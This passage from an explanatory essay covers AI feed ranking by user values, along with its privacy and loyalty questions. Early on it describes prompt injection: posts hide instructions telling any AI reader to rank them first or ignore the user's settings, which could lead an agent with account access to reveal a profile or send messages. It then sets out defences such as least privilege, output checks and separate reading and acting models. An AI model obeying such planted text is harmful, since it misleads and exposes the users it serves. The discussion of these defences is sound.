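Exaggerated explanations are meant to persuade the agent. A more direct attack is to put instructions in the content itself. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the posts it judges as text, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. A post might include an instruction for any AI that reads it to rank the post first or ignore the user's settings. The author could hide the instruction from people but leave it readable by software, so Ana would see an ordinary post and couldn't tell why it was ranked first.

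The damage depends on what the model can do. If it only labels posts, the attack can produce a wrong label. If it also has access to Ana's account, profile and messages, misleading text could make it reveal her profile, follow someone or send a message on her behalf. A browsing agent faces the greatest risk, because it reads pages written by strangers and acts on the same sites.

Creators can also influence the scorer without hidden instructions. If many feeds reward caring, people who want readers will write posts that score highly for caring. This partly benefits readers. For example, Ana's weight on explanation might encourage a reporter to explain the council's budget more clearly. Problems arise when it is easier to get a high score than to write a post that deserves one. A company might add a line about kindness to every advertisement and raise its caring label from 0 to 3 without making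 its readers any better off.

Search engines have dealt with writers like these for decades, usually by changing their formulas and keeping parts of them secret. An intermediary that promises visible labels and weights can't rely on secrecy as much, but it could watch for posts whose labels rise while users' opinions of them don't. If the average caring label for advertisements doubles in three months but readers don't find them more caring, the scorer needs new examples.

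For now, creators have little reason to write for programs that few people use. Instagram's topic controls reach a far larger audience, so creators have more reason to write for those.

### Separating reading from acting

The best protection against text meant to misdirect the model that reads posts is to give that model as little power as possible. Ana's scorer needs only a post and the definitions of the values, not her weights, her password or web access. Ordinary code can reject any output other than 19 whole numbers from 0 to 6.

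Under Ana's weights for caring, achievement and stimulation, the highest score a post can reach is

$$1 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 0 = 9$$

A successful attack could therefore put one bad post at the top of her feed, where she would see it and could block the author. It couldn't reveal her profile or post in her name. Labelling each post in a separate request also prevents text in one post from changing another post's label.

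This separation is harder to maintain in more capable designs. A model that orders the whole list has to read every post together with Ana's profile, so text in one post may affect how all the others are ranked. A browsing agent has to read a page before deciding where to go next. Its developer can still use one model to read the page and return a short summary in a fixed form, and another to choose the next step from that summary. The summary may still repeat the misleading idea, so the agent should ask Ana before it sends a message, buys something or follows an account.

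Records of past claims add to this defence, but they take time to build. In the first 50 requests of Hong and colleagues' simulation, exaggerating platforms won 73.2% of first places when agents kept no records, 56.7% when each simulated user's agent kept its own, and 39.3% when all the agents shared one. Later, the difference between shared and separate records almost disappeared, and sharing brought no clear gain in purchases of the target. So Ana's program could start with warnings from other users and then rely on her own experience. An operator would have to stop companies from filling the shared record with false complaints about competitors.

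### Running it locally, and loyalty in law

If Ana runs the program herself, no outside operator can sell places in her feed. Kapoor and colleagues thought in 2025 that effective agents would probably need too much computing power for personal devices for some time. A ranker that only labels posts needs much less than an agent that does her shopping and correspondence, so it will probably be practical sooner.

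Running the model locally doesn't make it trustworthy, however. Somebody else trained it, and a misleading post is just as effective against a model on a laptop. Ana would also have to install updates and notice problems that a professional operator might catch. Kapoor and colleagues suggest an encrypted private cloud as an alternative. This would allow a larger model, but she would have to trust the people who set it up.

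The law could impose a duty of loyalty on outside operators, like the one a lawyer owes a client. Ana's operator would have to rank for her benefit, refuse secret payments for placement and tell her about conflicts of interest. Kapoor and colleagues suggest credentials that certify an agent's duty to its user and identify a person or company accountable for its actions. They also propose independent clearinghouses that would check dealings between agents for fraud and manipulation.

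A duty of loyalty would make the clearest abuses, such as selling an extra point for caring, riskier for the operator. It would be harder to enforce when the operator's motive is less obvious. Suppose an AI company's new scorer favours articles from a publisher that supplies its training data. Ana would have to show that the company had skewed the ranking on purpose, and the labels contain enough ordinary errors that the company could blame those instead. A log of labels and model versions would help her, so the law should require operators to keep one.

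The law would also have to say what loyalty means when Ana's stated preference conflicts with her considered one. A court can more easily judge whether an operator followed her instructions and told her their likely effects than whether it gave her what was best for her. Operators might evade the duty by getting her to accept paid placement somewhere in a long contract, unless the law forbids this.

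### A value model that reveals politics or religion

Even a loyal operator has to store information that others want. A written profile may state Ana's politics or religion outright. Value weights can reveal them too, even if none of the values is political.

Suppose half the people in Ana's country vote for each of two parties. On each of three sliders, 70% of one party's voters and 30% of the other's choose the same setting as Ana. If the three choices are independent within each party, anyone who sees all three can estimate the chance that she votes for the first party as

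$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 93\%$$

One slider would have given only 70%. Real values overlap, so three sliders would usually reveal less than this. But Ana might have set 19 sliders. An employer, a political campaign or a government could learn a lot from a stolen file of these weights.

Under European data protection law, companies generally need a specific justification, such as the person's explicit consent, to use information that reveals political opinions or religious beliefs. The United States has no comprehensive federal consumer privacy law, as Kapoor and colleagues note, although California and some other states have their own. Even where a law applies, an operator may claim that a weight on tradition is only a feed setting. Regulators should judge the value model by what it reveals, because someone could still use that weight to guess how Ana votes.

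The platforms' own controls raise the same problem. Meta says that only the user can see requests made through Your Algo on Threads. That hides Ana's requests from other users, but Meta still has to process them to follow them. Instagram also encourages users to share their list of interests with friends, who may learn more from it than the user intended.

Ana can best protect her value model by keeping its weights on her device and applying them there to labels that a company supplies for posts. The company then learns which posts she may have seen but not what she wants, and it learns even less if it labels popular posts for everyone in advance. If she prefers to have an outside model rank the posts using a written profile, the program should send only the profile sentences needed for the ranking, without her name, and the operator should delete them afterwards.

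X can still guess at her values from her behaviour. If her program removes insulting posts about one party and she then likes many of the posts that remain, X can learn something about her politics without seeing the value model.
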